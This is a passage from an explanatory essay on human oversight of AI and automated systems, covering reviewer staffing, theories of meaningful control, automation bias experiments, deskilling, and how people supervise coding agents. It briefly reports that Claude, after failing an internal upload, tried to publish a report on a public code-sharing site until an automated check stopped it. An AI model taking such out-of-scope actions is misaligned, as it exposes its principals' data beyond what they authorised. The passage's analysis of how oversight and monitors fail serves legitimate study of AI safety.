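The calculation leaves out posts that the software examined and left alone, because platforms file a statement only when they act against something. Having people look for harmful videos that the software missed would require far more staff. Requiring a moderator to confirm every removal can also cause harm, because a video of an assault would stay up while it waited for review.

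The number of reviewers needed also depends heavily on the two-minute figure. If reviewers took four seconds, in line with the "quasi-automation" described in the Canadian parliament, about 185 people could review a million decisions a day. An organisation could then say that a person reviews every decision while spending a thirtieth of what proper review would cost.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions can measure how often the software is wrong, but it leaves most of the mistakes uncorrected. Suppose the software makes a million decisions a day and 5% are wrong. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 500 of the mistakes. If the reviewers judge correctly, it would show the error rate to within about half a percentage point, which is enough to tell whether the software is getting worse. The other 49,500 or so mistakes would stand. A sample can also miss a fault that affects only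 a small group. If speakers of a minority language account for 1,000 of the day's decisions, only about ten of those would be in the sample.

Appeals are an efficient way to find errors because they direct reviewers to decisions that somebody has a reason to dispute. Platforms reversed 30% of the decisions that users appealed. The error rate for moderation as a whole is different, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they will win, and many who were wronged never appeal. Appeals also don't amount to direct control, because the platform has already acted. For example, a small trader whose account is suspended for two weeks loses those sales even if the account is restored.

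The database figures need to be treated with some caution. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million decisions that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025, and found problems with the format, timing, consistency or completeness of all eight platforms' data. Earlier research cited in the paper found that X, Facebook and Instagram described heavy use of fully automated moderation in their own reports but didn't label the decisions as fully automated in the database. The 43% figure could therefore be quite inaccurate. X also took a median of 30.9 days to submit a decision, so a regulator who relied on the database might not learn about a faulty filter until a month after it began deleting posts.

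### A person who cannot judge the output

The knowledge in McDermid's condition should come from somewhere other than the system. For example, a judge who receives a computer's recommendation on a prison sentence can consult case law and hear the parties. McDermid warns that a reviewer whose only information comes from the system may end up clicking "OK" on whatever appears. A longer explanation from the same system doesn't obviously solve this, because the reviewer can't check it either.

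Understanding how an AI system works is different from being able to judge its output. If a neural network reports a bleed, a radiologist can check the scan without knowing how the network detected it. The radiologist has no comparable way to check a prediction that a patient will fall ill in five years. Examining the model's internals might help a researcher, but the radiologist would still have to wait five years to find out whether the prediction was right.

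Computer code is hard to oversee because a person can read every line and still not know what a change will do. Manheim and Homewood argue that watching an AI system edit a complex program in real time isn't meaningful oversight, since even the program's own developers often don't understand the effects of a change. They suggest using automated tests or formal guarantees (mathematical proofs that the program has certain properties) instead. They are probably right about large programs, though tests only cover what somebody thought to test. A programmer who reads a ten-line change to a small script is much better able to judge its effects.

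Feedback can also hide errors from people who check carefully. Manheim and Homewood mention predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen. If police send more patrols to one district because of the forecast, they record more crime there, and the records appear to confirm the forecast to an overseer who compares the two. To discover the mistake, the police would need information that the software hadn't influenced, such as a survey of crime victims.

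### Several systems at once

The number of possible interactions between software agents grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. An organisation that assigns one person to each agent might check every agent's work but have no one checking how the agents interact.

Knight's failure involved a simple version of this problem. One part of its order-handling system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) lists interacting agents among the conditions that make effective oversight difficult in practice, along with speed, scale and people's limited understanding of how agents reach decisions.

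Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, add that actions that each look harmless can add up to harm. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group, drafting replies, booking meetings and turning down unimportant requests. One polite refusal to a journalist is fine, but twenty may give the group a reputation for secrecy, and someone approving the messages one at a time might not notice the pattern. Monthly statistics might reveal it, but only after the refusals have been sent.

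### How people supervise software agents

AI agents combine the problems of time, volume and judgment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes them as systems that break a goal into steps and carry out those steps with outside tools, such as databases, e-mail or a web browser. They range from agents that need human confirmation for every action to agents that need none.

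Some of the best data on what users do with that choice comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Experienced users rely less on these requests. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions behind them. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

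Anthropic's researchers interpret this as a change of method, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. In the terms used earlier, users move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. This is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch the actions that matter. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A single interruption in a turn that long could leave many actions unexamined.

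The same researchers looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones. One explanation they offer is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample. Claude classified each action on its own, without seeing the customers' wider systems, so it could have missed a human check later in the process. The classifications also don't establish whether the person involved was paying attention.

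Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. When Claude instead presented a plan, users rejected it 39% of the time.

A 97% approval rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that 97% of requests are harmless. To test whether people were checking requests, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling the testers what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

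The testers had no code of their own at risk, and people probably take more care with a real project. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default for many customers. Even so, low personal stakes can't easily explain the drop within a session, because the stakes were the same at the first request and the fiftieth. The volume of requests seems to have worsened the testers' judgment. Experiments in other settings have found related effects of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

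People may oversee AI much better when they make fewer, larger decisions, such as approving a plan instead of each command. They see a plan once, in ordinary language, when they have an opinion about what should happen next, whereas a command interrupts them in the middle of something else. But a sensible plan can still go wrong in ways it didn't mention. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which nobody reading a plan to "upload the report" would have expected. The automated check stopped it.

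### Agents and the EU's oversight duties

The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that an overseer can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, override it, and halt the system safely. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties depend on a degree of control that is hard to establish over agents. An overseer would have to understand an agent's behaviour as it happens and have a technically workable way to halt or reverse it. A kill-switch, they argue, works only if somebody can specify in advance which events should trigger it, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do something nobody specified. A rollback, which restores an earlier state, requires a safe state to return to, and there is none once an e-mail has reached its recipient.

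Their argument about kill-switches is strongest for automatic ones. A person with a stop button doesn't need a complete list of triggers, but does need enough time and judgment to recognise that something is wrong. If the 0.8% figure is anywhere near right, rollbacks could work for most of what agents currently do. The difficulty lies in the small share of actions that are irreversible, and a provider could design an agent to ask only before those. This would fail if the provider couldn't tell beforehand which actions are irreversible, or if many reversible steps added up to a result that nobody could undo.

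Nannini and colleagues hold that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways that nobody can trace. In their view, the law fits the technology well enough to exclude some of it, at least in high-risk uses, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues see a poor fit between the two. Both papers agree that agents aren't automatically high-risk, so many of them fall outside these duties. For high-risk agents, the duties start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

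### Infeasible, or only expensive

When a company claims that direct human control is infeasible, it has usually already chosen how fast the system would act, how much it would be allowed to do, and whether to use it at all. McDermid argues that human control is always possible, because people can refuse to put a system into operation. That is true of human control in the broad sense, but the argument is less useful once the system is running, as with the vessel several days from port.

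How far the objection succeeds depends largely on where the deadline comes from. Knight's deadline came from its own router. No customer needed 1,500 trades a second from 212 orders, so Knight could have had the new code handle a few orders slowly until somebody confirmed that the trades matched them. With an automatic emergency brake, the deadline comes from the road. Slowing the brake would make it useless, and removing it would leave only the driver to respond to an obstacle. Designers can still limit what the brake does, such as how hard it brakes at motorway speed, but that means accepting some collisions to avoid others.

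Content moderation falls somewhere between the two. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' decisions enforced their own terms and conditions rather than removing content reported as illegal. Platforms could reduce the volume by having fewer rules, though users might object to the extra spam. They could also handle decisions differently depending on how much harm a delay would do. For example, software might remove an apparent video of an assault immediately and a person could check the decision later, while a person would confirm the closure of a shop's account before it takes effect.

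Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing each of the AI secretary's messages would defeat the autonomy that was the reason for using an agent. This is a fair description of the trade-off, but it doesn't show that review is impossible. At 36 messages an hour and 20 seconds each, the head of the research group would spend 12 minutes of every hour approving messages, which is tiresome but may be quicker than writing them. She could also let the agent book meetings freely but have it hold anything addressed to a journalist. Baum and colleagues want her to set rules like this before the agent starts, and to specify when it must hand a matter back to her.

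Competition makes some of these choices harder. A broker that slows its own router may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a software team whose sessions run for hours may find that approving each command delays the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about such teams, reports that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions lengthen or multiply in parallel. A rule that applies to every competitor removes part of this pressure. The SEC's market access rule, which Knight broke, required all brokers with direct access to the exchanges to have controls against erroneous orders.

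Cost can be a good reason not to have a person check something. Manheim and Homewood accept that for some applications, such as a text-based game, supervision may be unnecessary or cost more than the risk justifies. They want developers to say so openly and state the costs and benefits, and they warn that it is easy to call an application harmless without thinking about it. A platform's own estimate of how much supervision it can afford will tend to be low, because the platform keeps the money it saves on moderators, while users are harmed when they lose their accounts by mistake.

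## What an overseer needs and how often overseers succeed

Hiring enough reviewers doesn't guarantee that they will catch a system's mistakes. A benefits official with an hour for each file may still lack the authority to change a decision, the training to recognise a bad one, or the will to challenge a manager about it. Philosophers have tried to define what control requires beyond a person's presence, and psychologists have measured how well people check a machine's work. On average, people do this worse than most oversight rules assume, though their performance depends a lot on the task and on how an organisation sets up the job.

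### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from philosophical work on free will, specifically on when people control their own actions well enough to be morally responsible for them. In 1998 John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person's way of deciding must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. A severe phobia can violate the first condition by stopping people from acting on reasons they fully accept. Brainwashing violates the second because people still respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's.

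Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two ideas into conditions for machines. One condition, "tracking", requires a system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. They test this by asking what the system would do if the facts were different, an approach they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on software to tell whether children are present at a target. The software must be correct today and must also be able to detect children if they arrived, and the attack would have to change in response.

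A system can do well in tests and still fail at tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without mistakes. It had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The other condition, "tracing", requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody means any harm, but the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

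Neither condition requires anyone to act at the critical moment. A drunk driver who is unable to avoid a crash is still responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, an automatic brake could be under meaningful human control if it responds to what matters on the road and an engineer who understands its limits accepts responsibility for it. Designers can also change the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by adding a separate lane for a vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists.

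The hard part is deciding whose reasons a system should respond to. For a self-driving car, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven choose the traffic rules set by public authorities over an individual driver's reading of them. But they also say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because the weapon serves the commander's purposes. Counting this as meaningful control helps establish who is to blame, but it doesn't protect the victims. It also fits poorly with the requirement that a system respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, since the law of war seems relevant to any attack. They accept that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

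### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the overseer instead of the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that a person can do this only with all of the following:

- causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects
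- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help
- self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it through
- fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests

In their view, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

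Each condition can fail in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, collected several cases in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers used a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner, often without enough training to interpret the score. In the Uber crash, the employee at the wheel wasn't watching the road. Sterz and colleagues would probably call this a failure of self-control, and they note that some monitoring jobs are so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.

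The EDPS illustrates the need for fitting intentions with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 and sent people debt notices. Staff could in theory override it, but their managers set targets for the number of notices. The EDPS concludes that the staff had the power and the understanding but the wrong aims. That seems a little harsh, because an employee who gets into trouble for stopping a notice has less power than the rules suggest, whatever their intentions. In Poland, employment advisers could formally overrule a system that sorted job seekers into three groups, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In both countries, the weakness in individual reviewers' oversight came largely from their employers.

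The two theories differ most clearly over bad intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. They would call this oversight ineffective. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the system could still be under meaningful human control, like the weapon in the unlawful attack. The theories also treat the automatic brake differently. The brake can satisfy tracking and tracing with nobody on duty, but the four conditions describe a person who can still act, such as the engineer who can recall the car.

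Under both theories, an operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on, with no information about why, is not an adequate overseer. Neither theory specifies how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this open on purpose, because an overseer of a factory robot needs different things from an overseer of university admissions.

### When a reviewer reduces mistakes

One way to judge a reviewer is to count their mistakes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) does this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect something that matters from uncertain evidence. The theory distinguishes a reviewer's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from their *response bias*, the tendency to report an error on given evidence. Because of response bias, a nervous reviewer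 may report an error when a relaxed one with the same evidence would not.

Suppose a bank's software clears 10,000 payments, and 200 of them (2%) are fraudulent. A reviewer catches 70% of the frauds, stopping 140 and missing 60, but also blocks 10% of the 9,800 legitimate payments, which is 980. Total mistakes rise from 200 without the reviewer to 1,040 with the reviewer.

In general, let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. If an override always fixes a wrong output and always spoils a correct one, the share of mistakes after review is

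*p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × f*

Without review it is *p*. Review therefore reduces mistakes only if *p × h* is greater than *(1 − p) × f*, or

*h ÷ f > (1 − p) ÷ p*

At a 2% error rate, the right-hand side is 49, but the bank reviewer's ratio is only 7 (70% divided by 10%). Even if the reviewer caught all 200 frauds, the 980 wrongly blocked payments would still outnumber them. A reviewer who catches 70% of frauds has to wrongly block less than about 1.4% of legitimate payments.

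The same reviewer, who corrects 70% of wrong outputs but changes 10% of correct ones to wrong, would reduce mistakes if more than 12.5% of the software's outputs were wrong. So a reviewer who helped when the software was new can start to add mistakes as it improves, even if the reviewer performs as well as before.

Counting mistakes equally is often wrong, of course. A missed fraud may cost a customer thousands of euros, while a blocked payment may cost a phone call. With unequal costs, the condition becomes

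*h ÷ f > (1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a wrong override ÷ cost of a missed error)*

The bank's reviewer is worth having if a missed fraud is more than seven times as bad as a blocked payment, leaving aside the reviewer's salary. If it is ten times as bad, the reviewer reduces the total harm from 2,000 units to 1,580, even though the number of mistakes rises fivefold.

The bank could also change how the reviewer works:

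| Arrangement | Frauds stopped | Legitimate payments blocked | Total mistakes | Cost if a missed fraud counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| One reviewer | 140 | 980 | 1,040 | 1,580 |
| The same reviewer, blocking only when almost certain | 21 | 11 | 190 | 1,801 |
| Two reviewers who must both agree to block | 98 | 98 | 200 | 1,118 |
| One reviewer who sees only the 1,000 least certain payments | 105 | 85 | 180 | 1,035 |

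The row for the cautious reviewer follows textbook signal detection theory, which assumes that the evidence for good and bad payments forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width. With this reviewer's sensitivity, 190 is the lowest total possible at any level of caution. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the reviewer should hardly ever intervene. The row for two reviewers assumes that they make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic for colleagues with the same training. The last row assumes that the software's confidence ratings are reliable enough that 150 of the 200 frauds are among the 1,000 payments with the lowest ratings.

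Overseeing a system and measuring how often overseers succeed both depend on knowing which outputs are wrong. A bank eventually learns about most frauds, but it's harder to say when a hiring decision is unfair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a case in which ten men and ten women apply for a job and the system selects four of the men and three of the women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which counts as a sign of unfairness under the system provider's standard. But one more woman would make the rates equal, and an overseer who reads one application at a time wouldn't see the pattern. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the employer's overseer has to accept the provider's standard. Until someone settles that, it is hard to show that an overseer has missed an error, or that automation bias was the reason.

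### People who follow bad advice and people who ignore good advice

Automation bias can affect experts. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the EDPS uses as an example, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%. Experience helped, but the wrong suggestions still misled experts in many cases they could probably have judged correctly on their own.

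Explanations may not protect people from wrong recommendations. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when an AI system gave them a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much to pay back after investing borrowed money. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured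 men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out both, which reduced accuracy from about 91% to about 85%.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked alone, 474 saw the fair system's recommendations and 477 saw the generic system's. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

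Professionals who worked alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they stopped favouring women but still favoured Germans. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one.

But the professionals didn't follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most of them would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. This aversion did little to prevent discrimination, because the professionals often overrode the system but not specifically where it was unfair, so it still influenced the overall results.

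The experiment is an imperfect test of oversight because nobody asked the professionals to look for discrimination, and their pay rewarded them for picking good performers. A trained overseer with an explicit duty to check for bias might do better. Still, many organisations give an ordinary manager the final decision, and the experiment resembles that quite closely. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

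### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was small but statistically significant, at about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision. When people created something, such as a text, the combination tended to do better.

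The results also depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are more accurate than the system seem to be better at judging when to trust it.

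An example in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* helps explain the losses. A hospital tool makes the right diagnosis in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%. Suppose a doctor always goes with their own diagnosis and makes mistakes independently of the tool. In every 100 cases, the doctor corrects 8 of the tool's 10 errors but replaces 18 of its 90 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, so errors double from 10 to 20. To improve on the tool, the doctor has to recognise when to defer to it, which is difficult for someone less accurate than the tool.

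These experiments are now mostly of historical interest as a measure of performance, because AI has improved greatly since mid-2023. More accurate systems are harder for a reviewer to improve on. Suppose a system is wrong in 0.5% of cases, and missing an error does as much harm as overriding a correct output. For the review to break even, the share of errors the reviewer catches must be 199 times the share of correct outputs they override.

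Later work shows that people can still make diagnoses more accurate when they work alongside AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined several people and several AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and models made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. This is good evidence for combining opinions but weaker evidence for oversight, since a doctor who can overrule the models has a different role from a doctor whose view is one among many.

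Some overseers have also caught errors in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child-welfare workers in the United States who used a risk score to decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They could compare it with the caller's account and other records, the kind of outside knowledge that the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment lacked.

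Anthropic's 2026 test with paid software testers shows how much the value of manual approval depends on the stakes. The testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while Anthropic's ordinary users refuse about 3% of all requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at that 3% rate, they were about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, which is very poor. But a needless refusal wastes only a few seconds. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, manual approval would still be worthwhile as long as a dangerous command did more than about 220 times the harm of a needless refusal. Deleting a company's database would easily do that much harm. This calculation leaves out the time people spend on approvals. Anthropic's automatic check blocked far more of the same commands, and it is clearly better if its rate of false alarms is similar.

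### Losing the skill to intervene

Overseers may also lose skill because the system does the work for them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because a machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine does it properly. The person also keeps the tasks that the engineers couldn't automate, which are often the hardest.

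The clearest recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using an AI tool to spot these growths. It compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

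A fall of six percentage points in three months is large, especially for 19 very experienced doctors. The study can't prove that the AI caused it, because doctors weren't randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, and the patients or the workload may have changed. The size of the fall is also uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 10.5 points. But if the effect is real, it weakens a common argument for oversight, that a doctor can take over when the tool fails. Hospitals could test for the effect by having doctors do some examinations without the tool and tracking the results, as these centres in effect did.

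The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows what can happen when people have to take over suddenly. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots didn't recognise that the plane had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the pilots had too little training in flying by hand in those conditions.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

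Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world and finds that most rely on people to correct algorithms, although the evidence suggests people often can't. The rules then give government agencies an excuse to use flawed algorithms, because a person is supposedly checking them. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting it.

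In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a person is involved, although the evidence that the person reduces risk is limited. A patient may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the doctor had no way to check it. This reassurance is easy to provide, and an organisation that wants to use the system benefits from it whether or not the review works.

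Green's argument is weaker as a reason to drop oversight rules. If an agency would use the algorithm anyway, removing the reviewer leaves people with even less protection, and the child-welfare workers show that reviewers sometimes help. The argument works best against the assumption that a system is safe enough to use because an official reviews every case. The EDPS largely agrees, recommending public evaluation and approval before use. It says that authorities should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights instead of adding a reviewer.

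The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries about the reviewers themselves, whom she calls "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as the EDPS quotes her. She argues that people blame the operator for a failure even when the operator had little control over it, and overlook the company and its design.

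Operators are sometimes partly at fault, which makes such cases hard to judge. Prosecutors charged the employee in the Uber car but not Uber, and in 2023 the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment. An attentive driver might have braked in time. But Uber had designed a job in which most people would eventually stop paying attention, and the car's warning came too late to help. Gaube and colleagues warn of something close to this, where people are given responsibility without the means to fulfill it. By Sterz and colleagues' account, a person who lacks power or knowledge isn't morally responsible for the outcome.

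The EDPS wants organisations to respond to such failures with a full analysis of their causes. If a controller misses an alert, investigators should ask how many other alerts were on the screen and whether the procedures allowed enough time to act. Such an analysis makes it harder to blame the operator by default, but it doesn't settle who pays for the harm. An organisation that investigates itself also has reasons to stop early.

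### Remedies and the evidence for them

One way to make reviewers less dependent on the system is to have them record their own judgment before they see its output. Sterz and colleagues report that forcing people to think about a case first seems to reduce the system's influence on their judgment somewhat, though people like such systems less. It also takes up some of the time the software was meant to save. That may be acceptable for a radiologist with a difficult scan, but a content moderator with thousands of posts can't work this way.

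Other remedies direct attention to doubtful cases. The EDPS recommends that systems show how confident they are in each output and hand over cases they can't handle. Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal method called conformal prediction. The system proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. The system goes ahead if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. In some tasks, people who chose only from the set were more accurate. The promised 95% may no longer hold if the world has changed since the developers set up the method.

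How well people oversee an AI system also depends on what they learn beforehand and how the system presents information. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted from documents. The researchers varied what people learned before the task in one experiment and the display during the task in the other. Both changes significantly affected how well people found errors. The evidence on explanations is mixed. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which simple explanations reduced overreliance on AI in difficult tasks, and a 2021 study in which explanations could increase overreliance.

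According to the EDPS, research has found that people who experience a system's mistakes during training show less automation bias afterwards. Airport security extends training into daily work with a technique called threat image projection. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed it. The unpredictable images are meant to keep screeners alert when real threats are extremely rare.

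The same technique of planting errors would let a bank or a benefits office measure *h*, the share of errors that its reviewers catch. It could measure *f* by asking a panel of experts to re-examine a sample of overrides and approvals. Measuring *h* and *f* is better than counting how often reviewers agree with the system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have trusted the tool too much, or it may have been right 95% of the time. Planted errors would help show which, although they measure only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

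Better screens and training won't help people whose managers punish them for overriding the AI. The EDPS therefore recommends stable contracts, reasonable hours, enough time for each review, and protection for those who intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's work an overlooked but critical part of oversight. Sterz and colleagues draw on older work-psychology research linking motivation to varied tasks, a sense that the work matters, some freedom, and feedback on results. Few oversight jobs offer all of these. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, the professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

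The EDPS also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust of overseers into institutions, much as democracies do with officials. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate its overseers, involve several people in decisions, and publish the results when they test their oversight. Affected people could challenge decisions in court. Laux accepts that this wouldn't remove the risks, and the EDPS notes that it may fail if the whole organisation shares the same bias. A second reviewer from the same office, with the same targets, will probably approve the same bad decisions.

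Individual experiments, usually short ones with volunteers, support most of these remedies. There is much less evidence that they still work after a year, when the reviewer has seen thousands of correct outputs and the system has changed several times. An organisation that relies on its reviewers would have to keep measuring their performance, and it could find that for some systems no reviewer it can afford reduces the harm.

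## Where a person must decide or be able to override

Some laws require a person to take part in a decision however well the software performs. Suppose a benefits office has software that decides 99 of every 100 claims correctly, while its officials get 95 right. If only the number of mistakes mattered, the office should let the software decide. Lawmakers who still want an official involved usually give one of four reasons: the harm may be irreversible, a machine's decision may offend the claimant's dignity, the decision may need a value judgement, or someone must be accountable for it. Some of these reasons are more convincing than others when the software is more accurate than the official.

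### The reasons for requiring a person

The risk of irreversible harm is a weak reason to require a person to make each decision. A family that loses its home after a wrong refusal is no better off if a person made the mistake, and fewer families lose their homes if the software gets 1% of cases wrong and officials get 5% wrong. But the software's mistakes can cluster. Different officials mostly get different cases wrong, while a fault in the software might make it refuse every claimant with a foreign birth certificate in a single morning, and testers may have measured its 99% accuracy before that fault existed. That is a good reason to have someone who can notice the pattern and stop the software, but not much of a reason to have an official sign each decision.

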